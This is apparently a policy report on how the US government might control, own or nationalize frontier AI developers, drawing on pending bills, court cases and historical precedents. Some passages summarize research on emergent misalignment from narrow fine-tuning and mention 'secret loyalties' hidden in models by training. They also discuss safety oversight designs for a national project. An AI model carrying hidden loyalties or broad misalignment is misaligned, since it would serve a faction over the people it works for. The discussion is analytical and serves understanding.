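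Much of the current process is secret. By mid-October, according to Conner, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The cyber tests are classified, and Commerce never released the June 12 letter, although reporters obtained copies. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it did not name its approved customers or explain how officials had chosen them. Keeping the tests secret makes sense because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models to pass, but it is much harder to see why developers' obligations should be secret.

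The government is also demanding more of frontier developers. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, has given them until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government statutory power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in what else the government could make a developer do.

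| | Testing | Release | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Submit to evaluation by independent organizations | Hold back a model the government blocks, but meet no binding federal safety standards | No direct limits |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Submit to evaluation by independent organizations | Get approval before releasing any advanced model | No direct limits |
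| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; discussion draft) | Admit government evaluators, who test models before the company deploys them internally or externally | Meet federal safety standards and hold back a model the commerce secretary blocks | Keep within limits on how fast capabilities or inputs grow, and maintain human oversight |

Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The SAFE AI Act would go further, with tests before internal deployment and limits on growth. Unlike controls on sales, these measures would affect a developer's use of a new model for its own research, which can begin long before the model is sold. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations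 of models could appear in that time.

These powers are for stopping or slowing a developer. Hashim and colleagues give no indication that any of the bills would let the Pentagon demand a model or rewrite its usage restrictions.

### What release control is worth in an arms race

Early access is probably the most useful thing a state gets from controlling releases. With a month's head start, the NSA can learn which flaws a new model finds in American systems, and the owners of those systems can start fixing the flaws before attackers have anything comparable. But the agency receives the model with its trained refusals in place, so early access would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted from Anthropic in February.

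Officials could try to use release control as a bargaining tool, because a government that can shut down a company's best product in an afternoon is in a strong position to ask for other things, including military contract terms. Nobody has shown that the administration did this in June.

Denying a model to rivals is harder. It works best against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers, because rivals cannot get the answers they would train on. A bipartisan bill announced by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) would take the milder step of letting developers share information about such attacks. But withholding a model does not stop spies from stealing its weights, and it delays rivals only until they build something similar, which takes the best Chinese developers months. During that time, American companies also cannot use the model to secure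 their own software.

Controlling releases also does not give the state the ability to build the next model. Even after a successful order, the government has to wait for the company to build it. An order can also delay that work. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign researchers and engineers could not legally use the company's own best models.

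## Public ownership and a single national project

Public ownership would let the government decide what a frontier developer builds next, which control over a model's release does not. Some people have therefore proposed that the government own frontier developers or run a single project in their place, though most recent proposals have little to do with war. American law makes a takeover without Congress very difficult, and the developers' market value now makes any takeover extremely expensive.

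### The forms it could take

In a seizure with compensation, the state takes a company's assets whether or not the owners agree, and a court sets the price if the two sides cannot. In a purchase, the owners choose to sell. Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market on November 19, 2026, so a government with enough money could start buying them. The state can also take a minority stake, which leaves most of the shares with private investors. In a public-private partnership, the government and several companies pay for and run a project together. A national project goes further and could absorb the existing developers, or take the chips they need and leave them unable to compete.

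The Trump administration has already taken minority stakes in companies in other industries (Harrell, 2025, *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*). In August 2025 it acquired 9.9 percent of Intel in return for paying the company's subsidies early and releasing it from some obligations to build factories. The Pentagon agreed to take 15 percent of MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements. As a condition of letting a Japanese company buy U.S. Steel, the government took a "golden share" in the steelmaker. This share carries special rights, reportedly including a permanent say over moving the company abroad, cutting planned investment and relocating jobs.

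These deals show that the size of a government's stake in a company can differ greatly from its control over it. The government owns a tenth of Intel but, without a board seat, has little formal say over what the company makes. The golden share gives the government a veto but almost no share of the profits. A state that wanted to direct a developer's military work would find a golden share more useful than a tenth of the stock.

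Almost no statute explicitly lets the government take shares in return for a grant or permit. Officials rely instead on broadly worded laws, and Harrell points out that a company that has formally consented is unlikely to sue, even if it agreed under duress. Officials could take shares in AI developers the same way, since developers now depend on official goodwill when they release a model. A majority stake is harder to take, because under a 1945 law on government corporations, an agency needs authority from Congress to acquire a company that will act as a government agency.

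### Legal limits on a takeover

The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that the war effort could not do without steel. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against him. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Truman's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that being commander in chief did not entitle him to seize private property to keep factories running.

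Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence since. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies during labor disputes and decided against it, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

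A president who seized an AI developer today would probably be in the same position, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953. That power was still in force under Title II during the steel dispute, but Truman's lawyers called its procedure for taking plants "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". To requisition equipment or materials under Title II, a president had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that the government had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. Even if Title II were still in force, it would be hard to use against one frontier developer because there are several.

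Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is the one seizure power from the period that is still in force. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take possession of a plant or other facility whose owner refuses to supply them. A government lawyer could argue that a data center is a facility and a military version of a model is an article. That would stretch the law, which Congress wrote with factories and mines in mind, and the government would gain only temporary possession.

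*Youngstown* limits the president but not Congress, which could pass a law nationalizing a developer if the government paid for it. The ruling also protects an AI developer less well than a steelmaker. The Court decided the case within eight weeks and the owners got their mills back, but officials who seized a developer could copy its weights on the first day. Even if a judge later ordered them to delete the copies, the court could not easily confirm that they had done so or undo what they had learned.

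### The price of one developer

Courts usually define just compensation for a taking as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By comparison, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.073 trillion for the Pentagon for the year, excluding military construction and nuclear weapons, which other bills fund.

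| What the government would buy | Cost at $1.75 trillion | Share of the annual defense bill |
|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | 163 percent |
| Half of it | $875 billion | 82 percent |
| A tenth of it | $175 billion | 16 percent |

Buying the whole company would therefore cost almost 20 months of Pentagon spending. Buyers who want control normally pay more than the market price, and a 30 percent premium would raise the cost to about $2.3 trillion. The Pentagon's entire DPA funding request for 2027, $30.4 billion, would buy less than 2 percent of the shares.

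Nobody can say precisely what a court would award, because Anthropic's price is so unstable. Just before noon on that first day, the market valued the company at $2.01 trillion. By the close, its value had fallen by about $260 billion, or a quarter of a year's defense budget. The government's own conduct also affects the price. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the taking, but it would be hard to separate that fall from the effect of earlier threats and designations.

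The comparison with the defense budget overstates the burden, because the government would own a valuable company that it could later sell, whereas money spent on ammunition is gone. But much of the company's value comes from commercial customers, and some would leave if the Pentagon took over. Buying Anthropic would also leave OpenAI and Google in private hands, so it would not give the state control of frontier AI.

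Taking temporary control of a developer would cost the government less than buying it, but would not be free. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses it caused while running a coal mine it had seized in 1943 to stop a strike.

### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

The largest temporary takeover in American history was the takeover of the railroads during the First World War. A 1916 army funding law had authorized the president to take control of transport in wartime. After the United States entered the war in April 1917, the railroads tried to coordinate voluntarily, but by winter loaded freight cars had piled up around the eastern ports. President Wilson took control in late December. The government paid each company a rent equal to its average operating income over the previous three years and left most managers in place.

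Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the railroads as one network. His staff pooled freight cars, shared terminals between companies, cut duplicate passenger trains and ordered locomotives built to standard designs. The congestion eased during 1918. McAdoo raised freight rates by about a quarter, but he also raised wages, and the Treasury lost more than $1 billion over the whole period of federal control. Congress rejected a union plan for permanent public ownership and returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920.

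A takeover of AI developers could bring a similar gain by pooling chips that rivals now use for overlapping training runs. But Wilson needed the railroads only to coordinate better on work they already knew how to do, while AI developers would need to keep inventing better models every few months. The railroads' owners also got back much the same business after 26 months, whereas an AI developer that lost its independence for that long might fall several generations of models behind.

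The rent formula would not suit AI developers either. The railroads had long records of income, but an AI developer's price reflects the profits investors expect. A rent based on past income would give the owners very little, and a court would probably order the government to pay more.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the Second World War, Congress made nuclear technology a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the army's bomb program to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The agency became the sole owner of fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors, and of nearly every facility able to produce it. The Act also made ideas about making weapons or nuclear fuel secret, as "restricted data", from the moment anyone had them, even a scientist with no government funding. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide still ran plants for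 the agency as contractors.

The government still has its monopoly on nuclear weapons, but the monopoly did not keep rivals from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies who had worked inside the wartime project. The Act also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, a wartime partner, which then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The monopoly on civilian nuclear power lasted only eight years. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under license, partly because members feared other countries would take the lead in nuclear energy.

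Like nuclear technology, AI has both military and civilian uses and raises fears that a rival will steal it. The main difference is that the government paid for the bomb, while private investors funded and own the frontier models. In 1946, Congress mostly kept what the state already owned and had few private owners to compensate. Businesses also already depend on frontier models, whereas no business ran on nuclear power in 1946.

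Model weights are also much easier to copy than enriched uranium, but the comparison works better for the hardware used to train and run them. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries jointly control. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. A state that wanted a monopoly would probably find it easier to control the chips than the models.

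### Designs for a single project

A national project could use chips in this way. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president might use the DPA to make companies accept contracts for the project and to control who gets computing power. If the project took enough of it, no private company could train a frontier model, and the result would resemble nationalization without the state buying any shares. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

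The allocation power fits chips better than models, because a president could more easily make the finding of scarcity that the Defense Production Act requires. But a court might well treat an order that shut down a whole industry's research as a seizure.

Most of the paper is about how to run a government project safely, without taking a position on whether to have one. Congress would create a board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's approval to train a new model or give an AI system wider permissions. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff could object to decisions through a protected channel. Urgent warnings would travel on a system like the one US intelligence set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the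 leaders to stay willing to abandon the race if they cannot find a safe way to build AGI. Officials seem unlikely to do that after telling Congress they needed the project to beat China.

Belfield proposes a partnership among the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow in stages, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would give governments and companies a reason to join. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than one run by a single state or by large technology companies.

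Part of the argument is that frontier training will need hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company can afford. Investors have provided more money than that suggests. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in one sale, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Belfield also expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build, which is far too long for anyone who thinks the decisive models will arrive by 2030. More recently, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Forethought, examined how governments might build AGI together, but Forethought does not plan to continue most of that research.

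### Arguments for having only one project

Supporters of a single project expect better security, less racing between American companies and clearer authority. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, examines the first two in detail. It finds the overall effect of centralizing very unclear, but its best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good.

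A single project could be easier to secure because it would have fewer separate systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. Aschenbrenner relies heavily on this point. But a single project would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it sooner and with more resources. Some weaknesses increase with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of organizations, so a large enough project could be easier to penetrate than several smaller ones. The government could also impose strict security rules on several private developers without merging them.

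A merger would reduce racing within the United States, since no American competitor would be left. Forethought doubts the reduction would be large. Teams inside one project can also compete, and regulation could slow several companies at once. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

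A single national project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling computing power might lengthen it, which would leave more time to slow down later. But a large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might speed up in response. Officials who had justified the project as a race would also find it politically harder to pause, and Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety depends on their willingness to do that.

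The argument about authority is easier to accept after the Fable 5 affair, when nobody seemed sure who could decide whether to withdraw a model. In a state project, one chain of command would decide, which could matter greatly in an emergency. A clear licensing law could also establish who decides, without merging the companies.

### Concentrated power

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would give too few people too much power. With no Western competitor offering comparable models, the project would not be forced to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president than several companies could. Fewer outside experts could discover "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person or faction. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control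 of the country.

The government could reduce these risks by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby or buy media companies. Forethought replies that these safeguards would be policies that officials can reverse. A private developer, however, has to keep selling good products to survive, regardless of what officials want.

With a single national project, the country would lose the kind of public scrutiny that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic produced. The public learned about the argument over mass surveillance because Anthropic, a private company, refused the government's terms and then sued. If its engineers had worked for a state project, they could have objected internally or resigned, but the project would have had no contract to refuse and probably no standing to sue. Even people who think Anthropic was wrong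 benefited from seeing two courts examine the government's reasons.

Leaving AI to private companies also concentrates power. A few executives now make decisions that affect everyone, and voters cannot remove them. Forethought accepts that moving to a single project would add less danger if a few private developers would end up with most of the power anyway. But several companies can expose each other's misconduct, and the government can regulate all of them from outside.

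Competition also protects the military from technical mistakes. If a single project chooses the wrong research method, no American rival will show that another works better. One accident or act of sabotage could also stop all progress. The Pentagon would have only one supplier, the kind of dependence it complained about with Anthropic.

### Recent proposals for public ownership

On June 5, 2026, Trump confirmed that his administration was considering government stakes in leading AI developers. White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Under the proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that would let Americans share in AI companies' profits, possibly through dividends to households. Trump described this as making the public "a partner with the companies".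 A few weeks earlier, the government had similarly agreed to accept shares from IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies in return for about $2 billion in quantum computing grants.

Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted, and that two cabinet members disagreed about what to do with the shares. Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to finance Trump Accounts, the administration's savings accounts for children. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, opposed government equity and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

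None of these officials publicly linked the ownership stakes to military control. But the gift of shares does not seem entirely voluntary, since later that month OpenAI let the government choose the first customers for GPT-5.6.

Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further with a bill, introduced on June 18, that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Newsday reports that the tax would apply once a company reached $200 million in annual AI sales. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that it thought would hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI work.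 Sanders expects a 5 percent annual dividend to pay every American more than $1,000.

Because the bill uses a tax, the government would not pay for the shares, which at Anthropic alone would be worth about $875 billion. The owners would call this a taking without compensation. They could also call it a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. It would keep the developers separate, but one commission would own half of each, recreating some of the concentrated power that worries Forethought.

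The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share many of the senator's goals. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) did not reject taking company stock outright but thought there were better ways to achieve those goals. Two months later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued that the government should take over both companies if they failed financially. The companies' research staff would work in public institutions similar to the national laboratories, which the government funds to do research in fields such as nuclear power. Local or regional public utilities would run the data centers.

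Waiting for a collapse would solve most of the compensation problem, because a failed company is cheap to buy. So far, though, valuations have risen. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion three months after Schneier and Sanders published their proposal in August. Their other recommendations are roughly the opposite of what a government in an arms race would want: paying researchers on a civil service scale, limiting the resources spent on training and giving up the pursuit of AGI.

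The bill language on "potential nationalization" is milder than it sounds, because it calls only for developing options. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an Energy Department testing program. Section 5(b)(8) would have the program develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The Cairo Review found the same phrase in a later draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn. Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes that draft for telling the Energy Department to study nationalization.

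That clause would authorize officials to write proposals, not to take over a company. The bill's compulsory requirements are in section 4, which would make developers of the largest models join the testing program and hand over materials on request, possibly including their code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

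The two proposals that rest most directly on military competition both date from 2024.

| Proposal | What the state would do | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2024) | Fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program through contracts | Getting AGI before China |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Lead a joint project of developers and cloud companies | Winning the race and preventing theft |
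| Belfield (2024) | Build frontier AI with allies and companies | Safety, security and legitimacy |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Study options, including nationalization | Preventing or managing superintelligence |
| Trump administration (2026) | Accept minority stakes | Sharing profits with the public |
| Bernie Sanders (2026) | Take half the stock of the largest AI companies | Shared wealth and democratic control |
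| Schneier and Sanders (2026) | Turn failed developers into public laboratories and utilities | The public good |

Neither the Commission nor Aschenbrenner asks the government to buy or seize the developers. Those who do want public ownership mostly have other aims, some of which conflict with winning an arms race. Bernie Sanders, for example, says the American people must be able to slow AI down.

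## What a state can and cannot take from a developer

A government that bought or seized a frontier developer would get legal title to everything the company owns, but the company also depends on things it does not own, mainly its employees and what they know. The government could transfer some of what the developer relies on within hours, but it could not transfer the rest by order at all. The things it could transfer would lose value at different rates.

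### The parts of a developer

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, compares frontier developers with the steel mills that the Defense Production Act originally targeted. Both need land, electricity and very expensive equipment, but a frontier developer has to keep finding new methods instead of relying on an established process as a steel mill does. The times below are rough estimates, since no government has yet tried such a transfer.

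| Part | How an order could move it | How long it stays useful | What the state would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy the file to government hardware | Months at the frontier, longer for routine work | Later versions, and the developer's help when the model fails |
| Code | Copy it | Until the developer's methods change | The engineers who understand and repair it |
| Training data | Copy it | Years for general text, less for data made for one model | New data, and the reasons for past choices |
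| Computing power | Reassign data centers or chip deliveries | Several years | The work those chips were doing |
| Staff | Offer them jobs, since an order cannot make them stay | As long as they stay | Teams that worked well together |
| Tacit knowledge | Move the people who have it | Until research moves on | Most of it, if those people leave |
| User feedback | Copy past records | Months | The continuing supply from customers |

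Computing power is the easiest asset to reuse, because any competent developer can use more chips. jhallard thinks that redirecting chip orders would take months or years, but that another company with the skill to run an existing data center could take it over within weeks. Code and research methods are easier to copy but harder to use, because an improvement designed for one type of model may not work in another.

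The tacit knowledge is largely about training runs. Before a run, researchers choose settings such as how quickly the weights change, test them on small models and bet that the results will hold for a much larger one. According to jhallard, some experiments work very well for reasons nobody can explain, and some ordinary runs do worse than expected and need a long investigation. A state that copied the code would get the settings that worked last time, but not the judgment needed to choose the next ones. Few people have that judgment, and a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th.

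Customers who use a model show its developer which answers people prefer and where the model fails, and the developer uses this feedback to train the next model. A government could copy the existing records, but if it took the model off the market, customers would stop providing new feedback. Soldiers using the model on a sealed network would provide much narrower feedback.

### From a copy of the model to control of the company

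jhallard imagines a government that makes four demands in turn, each because the last one disappointed it. The story is invented, so it can explain how a transfer might fail but is not evidence that one would.

The government first obtains a model it already uses, but without contractual restrictions. jhallard calls this victory "a depreciating asset". Within three months the model is no longer among the best commercial models, and within a year it may be worse than those skilled hobbyists can run on their own computers.

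The dates of the Anthropic dispute show how quickly a copied model could fall behind. Suppose the Pentagon had obtained a copy of the best Claude model on February 27, 2026, the day its ultimatum ran out. Anthropic released Fable 5 102 days later, on June 9, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26. In early 2026, jhallard estimated that American developers led Chinese developers by about seven months. If that was right and the lead held steady, a Chinese model would have matched the Pentagon's copy by about September 27.

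Litigation would have taken nearly all of that time. The district court in California gave its final ruling on day 181, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25, day 210. If the Pentagon had had to wait for the appeals court, it would have received its February model just as Chinese developers were getting one as good.

The copied model would still do tasks such as sorting intercepted messages as accurately as it did on the first day, and armed forces often prefer a reliable, thoroughly tested system to the newest one. It would lose value mostly in tasks where success depends on beating an opponent. In cyber operations, for example, a model is useful for finding flaws that nobody has fixed. Once better models are widely available, defenders will have fixed many of the flaws that the old one can find, and a rival's newer model will find flaws that the old one misses.

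The imagined government therefore demands the newest model next. If it can demand every new release, its copies will stay current for as long as the company keeps producing good models. But each model comes with the refusals it was trained to make. In the story, the model refuses work that looks like part of an automated attack, and it will not sort English-language intercepts because they might come from Americans.

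The third demand is for a retrained model, which the company delivers after a legal fight, in twice the usual time. Finally, the government takes a role in directing the company. It can replace the chief executive but has no way to make researchers do their best work. By then staff, investors and customers are leaving, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

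This ending depends on how staff feel about the government. A former employee may overestimate how many colleagues would resist, and a developer whose researchers supported the government's aims would probably lose far less. The first two steps are more convincing because they depend only on the speed of progress and how developers train their models.

### Why refusals are hard to separate from ability

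A developer first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. The developer then trains it on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, adjusting the weights so that good answers become more likely. This second stage teaches the model to refuse some requests, but also to follow instructions and work out what the user wants. Both stages change the same weights, so the model file contains no separate list of forbidden tasks that an engineer could delete.

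*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) concludes that removing a model's safety training would produce "a fundamentally different system" that behaves unpredictably in targeting and surveillance. This is too strong as a general rule. Some safeguards are separate from the model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The versions of Claude for national security agencies also refuse less often, yet Hegseth praised Claude's abilities. A willing developer can evidently change some refusals and still have a very good model.

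A government can demand "the same model without its refusals," but that demand is much harder to write as an order because it is not a technical specification. The government would have to list which requests the model must now carry out and which it must still refuse, such as help with biological weapons. It would also have to say how much worse the model may get at everything else. Engineers could then test the retrained model, but only on a sample of what soldiers might ask.

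Suppose the model handles 1,000 randomly chosen test requests without a fault. By a standard statistical rule, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that the true fault rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the military made a million requests a day, up to about 3,000 of the answers could be faulty. Even that limit assumes wartime requests resemble the test requests, which they may not.

A model might pass every test in the government's order and still be worse at something nobody had thought to test, so the developer and the government could disagree in good faith about whether the developer had obeyed.

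### Side effects of narrow retraining

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on many others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They trained a model on insecure code, and it began to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the wider bad behavior disappeared.

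One explanation is that the model learns from the data what kind of author to imitate, and a malicious author behaves badly on every subject. Another is that the wider change is a by-product, because some adjustments that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small Chinese model. The paper identified a pattern of internal activity that existed before the retraining. Blocking this pattern during training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Applying the same block to the weight adjustments instead made almost no difference. This favors the first explanation, at least for this model.

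Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that retraining a model on a narrow task does broad but uneven damage. None of the several training schedules they tried taught the task equally well with less harm elsewhere. But the model's internal activity before the retraining helped them predict which answers would get worse, so a careful developer might be able to anticipate some side effects.

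Other researchers doubt that the effect is so dependable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that small changes in the training data could alter the result. The lengths of the answers explained most of an apparent fix, in which a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Some of what looked like misalignment may also have been a general loss of ability.

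None of these experiments retrained a frontier model for military work. The security course result suggests that side effects depend partly on what the training data implies about its purpose, so training for lawful intelligence work might do less damage than training on insecure code. The research is still a good reason to test a retrained model well beyond the tasks in the order. But the model becomes more outdated during testing, and a compelled developer has less reason to look for problems the government has not asked about.

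### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

Governments have nevertheless forced or pressed companies to share technology in wartime. When the United States entered the First World War, its aircraft makers were fighting over the Wright brothers' patent on balancing an airplane by twisting its wings. Courts had agreed that the patent also covered the hinged wing flaps used by their rival Glenn Curtiss. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) recounts that Wright-Martin, the company that inherited the patent, demanded $1,000 per airplane. It accepted much less after Congress passed legislation that would have let the government condemn the patents, or take them for public use.

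The manufacturers then put 130 patents into a pool. Each member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every airplane it built. Of that $200, $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss's company and $25 to the association that ran the pool. Wright-Martin and Curtiss could each collect up to $2 million. Members could also use one another's future patents, usually for free, although an arbitration board could award a royalty for an important advance.

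Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) gives American deliveries to the government and exports before and after the agreement:

| Year | Airplanes |
|---|---|
| 1916 | 411 |
| 1917 | 2,148 |
| 1918 | 14,020 |
| 1919 | 780 |

Output rose 34-fold in two years, but the pool probably contributed little to the increase. It was still in force in 1919, when output fell by 94 percent because the war had ended. The main cause of the growth was presumably the $640 million that Congress provided for military aviation in 1917.

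Historians disagree about whether the patents were an obstacle. The National Park Service's *Dayton, Aviation, and the First World War* takes the traditional view that the patent fight held American aviation back. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that government officials invented the problem to get the patents cheaply. Oxford University Press' *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014) points out that the Wrights never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after winning in court. It adds that the rate of patenting declined after the pool began and suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the pool depressed innovation.

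The pool gave manufacturers permission to build airplanes but not the skill. Curtiss's company, the largest American manufacturer before the war, received an order for 2,000 copies of a British fighter, the Bristol, and had to redesign it extensively because the army wanted a larger American engine. According to the National Park Service, no American-built Bristol reached Europe, and American pilots in US service flew only European fighters. The only American-built military airplane to reach Europe before the armistice was the DH-4, a British-designed observation airplane already obsolete when the army ordered it. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *De Havilland DH-4* attributes the early delays partly to the many changes needed to suit American production methods.

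American industry did much better with the Liberty engine. Carmakers had built 17,935 by the end of 1918, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *WWI Production*. The patent pool excluded engines, so this success owed more to the carmakers' experience of mass production than to shared patents.

### The wartime synthetic rubber program

The rubber program is a stronger precedent. In early 1942 Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut the United States off from 97 percent of its natural rubber. The government paid about $700 million for 51 plants and hired private companies to run them. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) reports that production of the main synthetic rubber, GR-S, rose from an estimated 3,271 long tons by mid-1942 to 756,000 in 1945.

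*Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the US Senate, describes how companies shared their patents and methods. Standard Oil of New Jersey had obtained the American rights to key patents from the German company IG Farben. The government seized them as enemy property. Standard disputed the seizure, but in 1943 it gave the government a free license for the life of the patents. The government could then license them free to any company that helped the war program and shared its own patents in return. The four largest tire makers shared their methods of mixing and preparing the rubber on similar terms. For butadiene, a gas that makes up most of GR-S, the government paid producers an eighth of a cent per pound to settle claims among themselves.

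The companies shared know-how less successfully. A committee worked well enough while only a few large companies took part. After others joined, requests had to go through a single part-time adviser, who also arbitrated patent disputes. A company could ask for useful information only if it already knew that another company had it. The royalty formula also discouraged companies from adopting a competitor's better process, because they might have to give up some of their own royalty.

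Officials also lacked the knowledge to choose between technical methods. Jesse Jones, the commerce secretary, whose agencies financed the plants, told investigators he had thought "all you could do with alcohol was to drink it". The original plan for making butadiene relied entirely on petroleum, which suited Standard's commercial interests, but alcohol turned out to be faster. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, calculates that plants using alcohol produced about three-quarters of all butadiene up to June 1944. Officials who took over an AI developer would face similar choices between research methods and would depend on advice from companies with an interest in the answer.

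The program produced about 1.34 million long tons of synthetic rubber during the war, and the country could hardly have fought on without it. But it delivered less than half of the 400,000 long tons of GR-S promised for 1943, and Field rejects the popular view that it was a miracle. Morris (2017), in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, judges the accompanying research effort ultimately a failure and concludes that competition does more for innovation.

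Synthetic rubber was easier to share than frontier AI. Companies had known how to make it for over two decades, and the program's participants recorded their work in 8,000 technical reports, according to *The Synthetic Rubber Project*. A truck tire would also have stayed useful even if an enemy had developed a better one. Although the government seized patents, the companies kept their staff and were paid for cooperating. The program is therefore good evidence that a state can pool a mature technology among willing companies, but not that it can take a technology that is still changing from an unwilling one.

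### Whether AI know-how is easier to move

AI know-how clearly can move between companies, because people take it with them when they leave. Anthropic's founders were senior OpenAI employees who left over disagreements about safety, and their new company reached the frontier. xAI began in 2023, and the Pentagon now counts its model Grok among the few good enough for its most sensitive networks. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans without being given control of an American company. These cases suggest that much of what a leading developer knows does not stay secret for long, or that capable rivals can work it out.

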